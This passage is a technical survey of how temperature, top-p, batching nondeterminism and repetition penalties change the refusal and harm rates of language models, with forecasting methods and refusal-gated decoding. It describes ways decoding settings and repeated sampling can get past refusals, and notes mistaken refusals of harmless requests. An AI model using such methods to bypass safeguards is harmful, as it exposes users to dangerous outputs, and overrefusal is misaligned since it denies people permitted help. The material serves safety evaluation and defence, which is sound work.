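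| Draws per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | α = 1, β = 99 | α = 0.1, β = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 50% |

A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish these sets. Curves with different values of α can also cross, as those for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B may have done.

To predict the result of a large test from a small one, Feng and colleagues first estimate α from n draws per prompt. If Rₙ is the share of prompts that produced harm in those draws, the forecast for N draws is

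R_N ≈ 1 − (1 − Rₙ) × (n / N)^α

If 100 draws per prompt produce at least one harmful answer on 40% of prompts and α is 0.3, the forecast is 70% for 1,000 draws and 85% for 10,000. In tests on 159 harmful requests, with prompts designed to get around refusals, forecasts from 100 draws were off from the true rate at 1,000 draws by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed frequency as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points. This method assumes that a prompt with no harmful answers in 100 draws will never produce one.

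The pattern doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the share of prompts that have produced no harm after N samples follows a power of N for large N exactly when the density of prompts near h = 0 follows a power of h. The paper also discusses an exception, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that produced harm on every prompt within the sampling budget. No prompts were very resistant, so the model's curve rose faster than a power law.

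Both versions imply that every prompt fails eventually, which is reasonable under plain sampling because softmax never gives a token zero probability. Truncation such as top-p could break this assumption. If it excludes every harmful answer to some prompts, h is exactly zero for those prompts and the curve levels off below 100%. A forecast fitted at one decoding setting may therefore be wrong at another.

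### From a small test set to a deployment

A deployed model mostly meets new prompts instead of the same one 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues try to predict the worst of these from a test set that is far too small to contain it. They estimate the harm probability of every test prompt, convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln h)

and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts that under fairly general conditions the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit that line and extend it.

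Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have harm probabilities of at least 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 0.01. The base-10 logarithms of these thresholds are −3 and −2, so going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the logarithm by two thirds. A straight-line forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for each further factor of ten. This gives a logarithm of −1.33 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and −0.89 for the worst in 100,000. The corresponding harm probabilities are about 5% and 13%, although the riskiest prompt in the test had a probability of only about 1%.

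Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using generated prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment, which could be high even when no single prompt was likely to fail. These forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

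Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass. This left out answers that gave the same information in other words. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword that suggested a harmful answer. Predictions of the worst prompt's probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but the keyword check was crude, since a refusal can also contain the keyword.

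Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They took 7,725 rewordings of the StrongREJECT requests, used a random 30% to predict the highest harm probability among the rest, and found the predictions reliable. The test was fairly easy, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets. Neither team tested what happens when users start asking about something new. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while a popular service would require a factor of a million or more.

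### Rare outputs under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding, which turns off random sampling, does not prevent rare harm from unusual prompts, such as the five requests to which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer even without sampling.

Wu and Hilton study rare outputs in small models run greedily on random strings of, for example, English words, hexadecimal digits or fragments of Python code. To find the true frequency of each output token, they ran three models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of string. They then tried to estimate, with only 65,536 runs, the frequencies of tokens that appeared at most once in 100,000 inputs. Ordinary sampling would almost never see such a token. Importance sampling did best, this time drawing inputs from a distribution that favours the token.

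The outputs in this experiment were arbitrary, harmless tokens, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that an operator could easily filter out any single token. But the experiment shows that outputs as rare as one in a billion can occur under deterministic decoding. Importance sampling also has to find at least one input that triggers the output. Otherwise its estimate is zero, even if the true probability is not. Wu and Hilton therefore also tested methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity without needing such an input. These were less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

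Much larger models also have rare failures under greedy decoding. Eshra and colleagues found prompts that caused extremely long answers in all twelve models they tested for this, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often such prompts occur. Repeating an ordinary prompt would not have revealed these failures, because they did not come from random sampling.

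### One setting at a time

Angell and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 throughout, as did Jones and colleagues in their forecasts of risk over a whole deployment. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues used 0.8 with truncation for their repeated requests, and Wu and Hilton used 0. Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of temperature, because they also differ in their models, prompts and definitions of a bad output. Angell and colleagues' only comparison of decoding methods is between one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled ones. Measuring the effect of a setting requires testing several values of it with the same prompts, model, judge and number of draws, as in experiments that count decision flips across temperatures.

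Importance sampling could reduce the number of answers needed for such comparisons. P in the formula can be the probability of an answer at any temperature or top-p, so researchers could judge one batch of answers from the less safe model and reweight it for each setting. The estimates would be less reliable for settings where the original model's harmful answers differ more from those in the batch, especially high temperatures, which spread probability over texts that the less safe model rarely writes.

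## Experiments that vary temperature and top-p

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) isolated the effect of temperature by changing it while keeping the prompts, models and judge the same. It tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests used plain wording, with no tricks to get around safety training. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Top-p and top-k were off throughout.

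### How often the label changes

A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance (limited help with caveats) or full compliance. Larsen counts a prompt as flipping if its answers don't all get the same label. Over all 20 answers, 18.4% of prompts flipped for Gemma 3 and 26% to 28% for the other three models. The table shows how many flipped among the five answers at each temperature.

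| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average rises from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1.0.

A flip rate also depends on how many answers the researcher collects. If a model complies with probability q and otherwise refuses, the chance that k answers don't all agree is

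1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

At q = 1%, the chance of a flip is 5% with five answers and 18% with 20. At q = 50%, it is 94% with five answers. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of answers are therefore not comparable.

Most of the prompts that flipped did not get both a refusal and a fully compliant answer. The average flip rate over all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when it counted as full compliance. A prompt that got both a refusal and a fully compliant answer flips under both scorings, and every other flipping prompt flips under only one, so the share of prompts that got both is 11.4 + 17.8 − 24.9 = 4.3%. More than half of the flipping prompts never got a fully compliant answer.

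The flips were also concentrated on certain topics. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of those about self-harm. The copyright requests had an average compliance rate of 46%, close to the level at which flips are most likely. A high flip rate on this test set partly reflects uncertainty about requests for song lyrics and book passages, which most people would consider less dangerous than the other requests.

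Although flips increased with temperature, full compliance was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests the higher temperature may have made some answers too incoherent to count as compliance. But Howard and colleagues classed only 0.1% of Qwen 2.5's answers to harmful requests as degenerate or unclear at the same temperature, with truncation on. The odds rule for temperature could also explain this result. Raising the temperature makes compliance less likely on prompts where a model is more likely to comply than refuse, and decreases on a few such prompts can outweigh small increases on many others.

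### Why greedy answers vary

Greedy decoding makes no random choices, so all five answers to each prompt at T = 0 should have been identical. Llama 3.1 gave character-for-character identical answers on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so on only 17.6%.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and the split can depend on how many requests the processor is handling at once. The answer to a user's question can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab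 that identifies this as a primary reason why most hosted models seem nondeterministic to users.

These errors are tiny, and according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), they change a greedily chosen token only when they exceed the gap between the top two probabilities. In the paper's tests of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with different batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), the top token's probability varied with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and about 0.07 in float16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured errors eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and 8,192 times as large in float16 as in the 32-bit format float32. These ratios match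 the formats' precision, since float16 has three more binary digits than bfloat16 for the fractional part (2³ = 8), and float32 has 13 more than float16 (2¹³ = 8,192).

Greater precision uses more memory and slows the model down. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to leave a wider gap between the top two tokens. On a set of school mathematics problems, this removed 35% of the token changes but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

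A changed token usually makes little difference ("the" instead of "that", for example), but it can matter a great deal if the tie is between the first word of a refusal and the first word of a compliant answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for such cases by running the same prompts greedily under different batch conditions. Across three small models, the automatically scored safety label changed in 0.51% of comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were refusals worded differently, and the corrected rate was about 0.16%.

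A larger test with 15 models found flip rates between 0 and 2.39%. Of these flips, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way, so the flips didn't generally favour harm. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the unstable cases from the first test on a single machine. With the standard version of the program vLLM, 22 of the labels flipped again, but none did with a vLLM option that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. This is good evidence that batching caused the flips.

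In Larsen's experiment, some of the flips at T = 0 came from the judge instead of the model. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label identical texts differently. Among the prompts with five identical answers, it did so on 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5, so it caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. If it was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen 2.5's prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives one or two flips out of about 45, so nearly all of that model's flips required a difference in the text.

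Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts flipped at T = 0, much more than Kadadekar's corrected 0.16%. But Larsen counted any disagreement among five answers, using three labels and no human review, on a test set with many borderline requests. Neither figure means that greedy decoding is as variable as sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding errors also shift token probabilities at higher temperatures. At those temperatures, though, the random draw usually matters far more.

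### Average harm at ordinary temperatures

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested whether temperature is more dangerous for compressed models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes its calculations less exact. The experiment covered nine models at three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. It collected 2,000 answers for each of 161 combinations, about 322,000 in total, and a panel of six judge models labelled them.

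Compressing the models from 16 bits to 4 bits did not raise the harm rate for seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose harm rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature made the more vulnerable models much less consistent, with flip rates of up to 53.0% at T = 1.0, even where the average harm rate changed only modestly. Compression and temperature together mostly had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

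Smaller comparisons also find that average harm changes little or in different directions:

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 over five random seeds. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness score of models based on Llama, but it had no clear effect on those based on Mistral.
- *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) tested Llama 3 with top-p 0.9. Between T = 0 and T = 0.8, the average refusal rate on harmful requests went from 99.1% to 99.6%, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.6% to 30.0%.

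In the second comparison, the higher temperature did slightly better on both measures, but a half-percentage-point change in a refusal rate near 99% could easily be due to chance.

Single examples are even less informative. *Q-resafe* (2025) shows a request that got a safe answer at T = 0.9 and a harmful one at T = 0.7, and attributes the difference to the lower temperature. Under the odds rule, lowering the temperature can have this effect on a prompt where the model is more likely to comply than refuse. But both answers were random draws, and sampling twice at T = 0.9 might also have produced one safe answer and one harmful one.

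### Refusals at higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues tested temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, which some people use to get more varied stories or ideas. They ran seven open models on 2,650 prompts, 1,300 that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. Each model first answered every prompt greedily and then ten times at each temperature, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. On 50 answers that three people also read, the panel agreed with the human majority on 45 and called the other five refusals when most of the readers did not.

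The main measure was how often sampling produced a coherent refusal on prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. At T = 2.0 the average was 91.9%. Results ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on another. Some of the lost refusals became incoherent text instead of compliance. Such text made up as much as 7% of Qwen3.8-27B's sampled answers on one group of prompts.

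The losses look larger with ten samples per prompt. At T = 2.0, at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding. At T = 1.0, a common default, the range was already 3.2% to 17.2%. The losses were concentrated on certain prompts. Gemma-4-E4B lost about 13% of its greedy refusals per draw, so if every prompt had been equally at risk, about 75% would have lost at least one refusal in ten draws. Only 38.2% produced a coherent non-refusal, though part of the gap exists because incoherent answers were excluded.

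A coherent non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful. Of the 1,107 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 88 were requests it should have answered, so a non-refusal there corrects a mistake. Even when a request is harmful, the model can answer it without saying anything dangerous. Howard and colleagues looked at 31 prompts whose greedy answers seemed to comply at first and then declined. Of 310 samples for these prompts at T = 2.0, 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful. When the greedy answer was a harmless non-refusal, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at high temperature were harmful.

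### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues then tried to keep the greedy refusals while leaving all other answers as varied as before. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, starts with a list of refusal openings for each model. Most are standard phrases. The researchers add others from the model's own refusals, but only if at least 98% of the training answers containing them were refusals. For each prompt, the method then works as follows:

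1. The model starts a greedy answer, called the probe.
2. After each of the first three tokens, the program checks whether the text still fits an opening on the list. "I" fits because it could become "I cannot".
3. If the text stops fitting, the program discards the probe and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If the text still fits after three tokens, the model continues greedily, and the program returns the finished answer if it still matches a refusal opening. Otherwise it discards the text and samples.

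Discarding the probe is important because the model's answers to harmless prompts would be less varied if it continued from the greedy tokens. When it starts again from the prompt, any prompt that passes the gate gets exactly the same distribution of answers as in ordinary sampling. The program keeps the results of processing the prompt, so the model doesn't have to process it again.

At T = 2.0, the method preserved an average of 98.3% of the refusals given under greedy decoding, up from 91.9% without it. The table shows how many of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers.

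| Model | Ordinary, T = 1.0 | Ordinary, T = 1.5 | Ordinary, T = 2.0 | Gated, T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

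For every model, gated decoding at T = 2.0 did better on this measure than ordinary sampling at T = 1.0.

On prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the probe usually ends after one to three tokens and adds 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time. Generating a whole greedy answer and then checking it preserves almost the same share of refusals but nearly doubles the time. A variant of the method reads the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and skips the probe when that activity clearly predicts that the model won't refuse, which reduces the delay to at most 0.5%.

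Howard and colleagues also tried classifiers that send suspicious prompts to greedy decoding. Two of these preserved about as many refusals, but they also flagged many prompts that the model would have answered anyway. On one test set, one of them sent 77% of such prompts for Llama-3.1-8B to greedy decoding. The model would still answer those prompts, but it would give the same answer to a prompt every time.

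The share of greedy refusals that the gate missed ranged from 2.5% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 20.3% (Qwen2.5-7B). Many of these refusals avoid the stock phrases by changing the subject, or by objecting that something is illegal without saying no. After each miss the program sampled an answer, and between a fifth and two fifths of these answers were not refusals. A few misses came from numerical variation, which made the probe open differently from the model's earlier greedy answer to the same prompt.

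Gated decoding only restores what the model would have done under greedy decoding, so it gives no protection where the greedy answer complies. Of the requests it should have refused in the largest test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% with greedy decoding and 75.7% with gated decoding at T = 2.0. The slight gain came from prompts that passed the gate and then happened to be refused during sampling.

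Gated decoding also preserves the mistaken refusals that greedy decoding produces. On one set of harmless requests, Gemma-4-E4B gave a coherent answer to 76.6% under ordinary sampling at T = 2.0 and to 68.5% with the gate, the largest loss in the experiment. An operator who wants varied answers must decide whether the greedy refusals are worth keeping, which depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse only when it should.

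### Average harm, flips and the worst of several answers

These experiments seem to disagree about whether temperature matters, but they measure different things. Suppose that every answer either refuses or is harmful, and that h is the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt. For k answers to each prompt, the three measures are

- harm rate: the average of h
- flip rate: the average of 1 − h^k − (1 − h)^k
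- share of prompts with at least one harmful answer: the average of 1 − (1 − h)^k

The table uses an invented set of 100 prompts. At T = 1, the model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time on each of 10 weak prompts and 1% of the time on each of 90 guarded ones. The odds rule gives the probabilities at other temperatures. The last two columns assume ten answers per prompt.

| Decoding | h, weak prompts | h, guarded prompts | Harm rate | Flip rate | At least one harmful answer |
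|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| T = 1 | 60% | 1% | 6.9% | 19% | 19% |
| T = 1.5 | 57% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 43% | 43% |

Going from greedy decoding to T = 1 reduces the harm rate by about a third but nearly doubles the share of prompts that produce harm at least once. This resembles Larsen's results, where compliance was lowest at the temperature with the most flips. From greedy decoding to T = 1.5, the harm rate hardly changes while the flip rate rises from 0 to 43%. Prasad and Pal found a similar pattern in their more vulnerable models.

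The greedy row shows why a low flip rate isn't evidence of safety. A model that always helps with the same ten harmful requests has a flip rate of zero.

The relevant measure depends on how people use the model. If each user asks once and accepts the answer, the harm rate gives the expected number of harmful answers. If someone keeps asking until the model complies, the last column is more relevant, and greedy decoding is safer because repetition gains almost nothing. The difference becomes very large with enough attempts, as in the test by Angell and colleagues with 10,000 samples per request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a similar problem with comparisons between models. Some models with similar scores on a standard safety test differed more when the same prompts were repeated.

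The flip rate is mainly useful for judging how far to trust a single answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge, Larsen found that one answer matched the majority label of five for 98.7% of prompts at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt when a test mixes temperatures, which gives about 95% agreement with the majority. Agreement with the majority is a reasonable standard for deciding how a model usually responds, but not for detecting rare harm. If a model complies with a request once in 1,000 times, the majority label is refusal, and three answers will miss the compliance 99.7% of the time, even though all three match the majority.

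### Changing top-p while temperature stays fixed

None of the three main experiments varied top-p or min-p at a fixed temperature. Larsen turned truncation off; Prasad and Pal varied models, precision and temperature; and Howard and colleagues used one truncation scheme per model. Few studies isolate the effect of truncation, and the clearest examples measure biased outputs, which are much more common than the harmful answers in refusal tests.

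In the earliest of these experiments, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (*An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, 2022) varied top-p from 0.1 to 0.9, top-k from 10 to 2,000 and temperature from 0.4 to 0.9, one at a time. They had GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two models without safety training, continue phrases such as "The man worked as" 100 times at each setting. Automatic tools measured how many continuations had a negative tone or showed low regard for the group named in the phrase.

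Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text, with correlations above 0.83. When top-p increased, the share of GPT-Neo's continuations with low regard for Christians rose from 14.2% to 34.9%, and for atheists from 37.6% to 45.5%. The gap between the groups narrowed only because results worsened more for Christians, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would have concluded that a high top-p was fairer.

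Low top-p values can also produce stereotyped text. In one example from Dhamala and colleagues, the model made the woman in the prompt a prostitute at top-p 0.2 and a social worker at top-p 0.8. A low top-p keeps only the most likely words, which can be stereotypes if the model was trained on ordinary web text.

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing only the decoding settings could substantially raise the rate of harmful answers from models with safety training.

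*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also varied the two settings separately, and measured how often models agreed with biased statements about Nepali society. Top-p had a small effect on average agreement, which rose from 0.364 to 0.414 as top-p went from 0.3 to 0.85 and stayed there up to 1.0. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 had a slightly larger effect, increasing average agreement from 0.36 to 0.43. Bias in the models' free completions of sentences hardly changed with top-p.

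Howard and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence about truncation and refusals. Qwen2.5-7B ran with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, the strictest truncation of the models that used top-p. If a model had only one way to refuse and one way to comply, top-p 0.8 would rule out compliance whenever refusal had a probability of at least 80%. Yet at T = 1.0, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers for 17.2% of refused prompts, the highest share of any model. Llama-3.1-8B, which used a different truncation method, had the lowest share.

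This shows that cutting unlikely tokens at each step leaves many non-refusals possible. A model may divide its refusals among several openings, so that none is likely enough to exclude the alternatives, or the same opening may lead to either a refusal or a non-refusal. This doesn't show that strict truncation is harmful, since the models also differ in their safety training, and Qwen2.5-7B might have done worse without strict truncation.

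The experiment can't fully separate temperature from truncation either. By default, vLLM applies temperature first, so raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 also increases the number of tokens that top-p keeps. Some of the refusals lost at T = 2.0 might therefore have remained if vLLM had truncated first. Running the same prompts with the two steps reversed would be enough to test this.

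## Repetition penalties and format constraints

Changing the temperature or top-p never changes which token is most likely, so it has no effect on greedy decoding. Repetition penalties and format constraints can demote the most likely token, and a format constraint can remove it. Operators usually add these settings for reasons unrelated to safety, but adding either one may cause a model that always refuses a request under greedy decoding to stop refusing.

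### Three penalties

Language models sometimes get stuck and write the same thing over and over. The common repetition penalty discourages this by changing the score uᵢ of every token that has already appeared. With a factor θ above 1,

uᵢ′ = uᵢ / θ if uᵢ is positive

uᵢ′ = uᵢ × θ if uᵢ is negative

Both operations lower the score (dividing a negative score would raise it). The penalty is the same for every repeat of a word, whether it is the second use or the hundredth. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.2 as a standard value for θ.

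Suppose a word that has already appeared has a score of 10, and the only other candidate, which hasn't appeared, has a score of 8. The first word has a probability of 88%. A repetition penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to about 7.7 and its probability to 42%, so greedy decoding picks the other word.

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes two other penalties, called frequency and presence penalties, which subtract from the score. Eye AI's *Parameter details* reproduces OpenAI's formula, which amounts to

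uᵢ′ = uᵢ − cᵢ × α_frequency − [cᵢ > 0] × α_presence

Here cᵢ is the number of times the model has already produced the token, and the square bracket equals 1 if the model has produced it at least once and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty applies only once, while the frequency penalty grows with every use. With α_frequency = 0.3 and α_presence = 0.5, a token that the model has used five times loses 5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 2 points, which would lower the score of 10 to 8, the same as the competing token's.

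### The arbitrary zero point

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities the same, so the training objective doesn't determine where zero should be. But the common repetition penalty treats positive and negative scores differently and changes large scores more than small ones. The table shifts both scores from the example by the same amount, then applies a penalty factor of 1.3 to the repeated word. Before the penalty, the repeated word has a probability of 88% in every row.

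| Shift | Repeated word | Rival | Repeated word after penalty | Its new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 20 | 18 | 15.4 | 7% |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 7.7 | 42% |
| −10 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 88% |
| −20 | −10 | −12 | −13 | 27% |

The same factor can therefore penalize a token heavily in one model and lightly in another, or vary in strength from one step of an answer to the next. Subtracting 2 points from a score, by contrast, divides the token's odds by about 7.4 no matter where zero falls on the score scale.

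The zero point can also move within a single piece of software. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the company's score-adjusting functions may receive raw scores in ordinary decoding but logarithms of probabilities in beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel. These logarithms are never above zero. A word with a probability of 88% has a logarithm of −0.13. A penalty factor of 1.3 changes this to −0.17, but the word's probability stays at about 88%, so a penalty that reverses the ranking in ordinary decoding would have almost no effect here.

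### Penalties on words from the prompt

In vLLM's *sampling params*, the repetition penalty applies to tokens in both the prompt and the answer, while the presence and frequency penalties apply only to tokens in the answer. Hugging Face's repetition penalty also includes the prompt by default, though users can exclude it. OpenAI's formula counts only tokens the model has produced.

A repetition penalty that also counts tokens in the prompt can weaken refusals. An operator's instructions may tell the model to decline certain requests with the words "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", or the model may have refused something earlier in the conversation. In both cases the words of the refusal are already in the prompt, so the penalty makes them less likely from the first token of the next answer.

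Suppose the refusal opening has a score of 20 and the compliant opening has a score of 13.1, so the model complies 0.1% of the time. If only the refusal opening has appeared before, a repetition penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to 15.4 and raises the chance of complying to 9%. If both openings have appeared, the penalty divides both scores by 1.3, which changes the odds between them just as a temperature of 1.3 would. The chance of complying then rises only to 0.5%.

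The penalty can also make harm less likely by lowering the probability of words already in the prompt. A request for dangerous instructions usually names the thing the user wants to make, and a useful answer would have to repeat many of those words. The overall effect depends on the words in the prompt, so it is hard to predict without measuring it.

### Loops and broken text in Gemma 4

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied four of Google's open Gemma 4 models, which often get stuck in repetition loops when asked for long lists of facts. The tests used a temperature of 0.7, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 and no repetition penalty. Across eight list requests, between 8% and 11% of each model's answers ended in a loop. The worst case was the smallest model, E2B, which looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one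 of its lists, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans".

The researchers also let the two largest models write longer answers, up to about 8,000 tokens, on the three requests most likely to cause problems. The table shows how 48 answers from each model ended, with and without a repetition penalty of 1.15.

| Outcome | 26B, no penalty | 26B, 1.15 | 31B, no penalty | 31B, 1.15 |
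|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same phrase | 17 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Repeated the same list entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Kept correcting itself until the limit | 17 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Finished | 14 | 29 | 16 | 18 |

The repetition penalty doubled the number of answers the 26B model finished. It removed most of the 31B model's exact loops, but nearly all of those answers then failed to finish in some other way. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't retrieve the facts it needed, and a penalty can't supply them.

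A stronger penalty damaged ordinary text. The researchers asked the E4B model 30 times for a long program in the language Rust. With no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, all 30 answers were sound. At 1.30, 22 ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented code. For example, Rust programs use the command "writeln!" many times, and the penalty made that command so unlikely that the model wrote "writable!", which doesn't exist. The 31B model wrote sound code at all three settings, perhaps because the correct commands were more probable than the alternatives by a wider margin, though Lazaridis and colleagues didn't measure this.

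At a penalty of 1.30, the wording of refusals changed too. "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus" or "I cannot assist with such". Lazaridis and colleagues give these as examples and don't count how often such changes occurred. Both are still refusals and keep the usual opening. But if a penalty changed the opening itself, a judge that looks for stock phrases could misclassify a refusal as a harmful answer, and refusal-gated decoding could fail to detect it.

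Editing a model's weights can also prevent loops. The same researchers disabled three of E4B's 430,080 editable neurons, and loops fell from 18 to 2 in 96 answers on new tests without a penalty. An operator who can only adjust decoding settings can't make this edit.

### Penalising repeated phrases

Loops are especially common in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Ginart and colleagues report that open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen's QwQ generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid them. An operator who lowers the temperature of such a model to make its refusals more reliable may therefore cause loops, then add a repetition penalty that weakens the refusals again.

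Ginart and colleagues tested two of these models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, on difficult science and mathematics questions with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. Even at its best setting, the repetition penalty left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. Raising the penalty further led to more loops, because the model then had trouble using spaces and full stops. At a factor of 1.5, as many as 90% of QwQ-32B's answers to one set of mathematics problems contained loops.

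The frequency penalty failed even at low values, probably because the answers were long. If a model has written 200 commas, a frequency penalty of 0.3 subtracts 60 from the comma's logit, which divides its odds by about 10²⁶. As the penalty effectively bans one common token after another, the text becomes incoherent. The model eventually repeats a single token until the penalty on it grows too large, then switches to another.

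The paper's alternative, the LZ penalty, borrows from the Lempel-Ziv method of file compression, which saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a reference to its earlier occurrence. At each step, the program takes the most recent tokens (up to 32) and looks for the longest match in the 512 tokens before them. It then gives every possible next token an adjustment, measured in bits:

- between −1 and 0 if the token would continue the matching passage
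- log₂ δ if the token doesn't continue the match but last appeared δ tokens back in the window
- log₂ of the vocabulary size, about 17, if the token isn't in the window.

The program multiplies the adjustment by 0.15 and adds it to the token's score. A new token can therefore gain at most about 2.7 points on one that continues a repeated passage, which multiplies its relative odds by about 15. This limit doesn't depend on the answer's length, and the program ignores anything outside the window.

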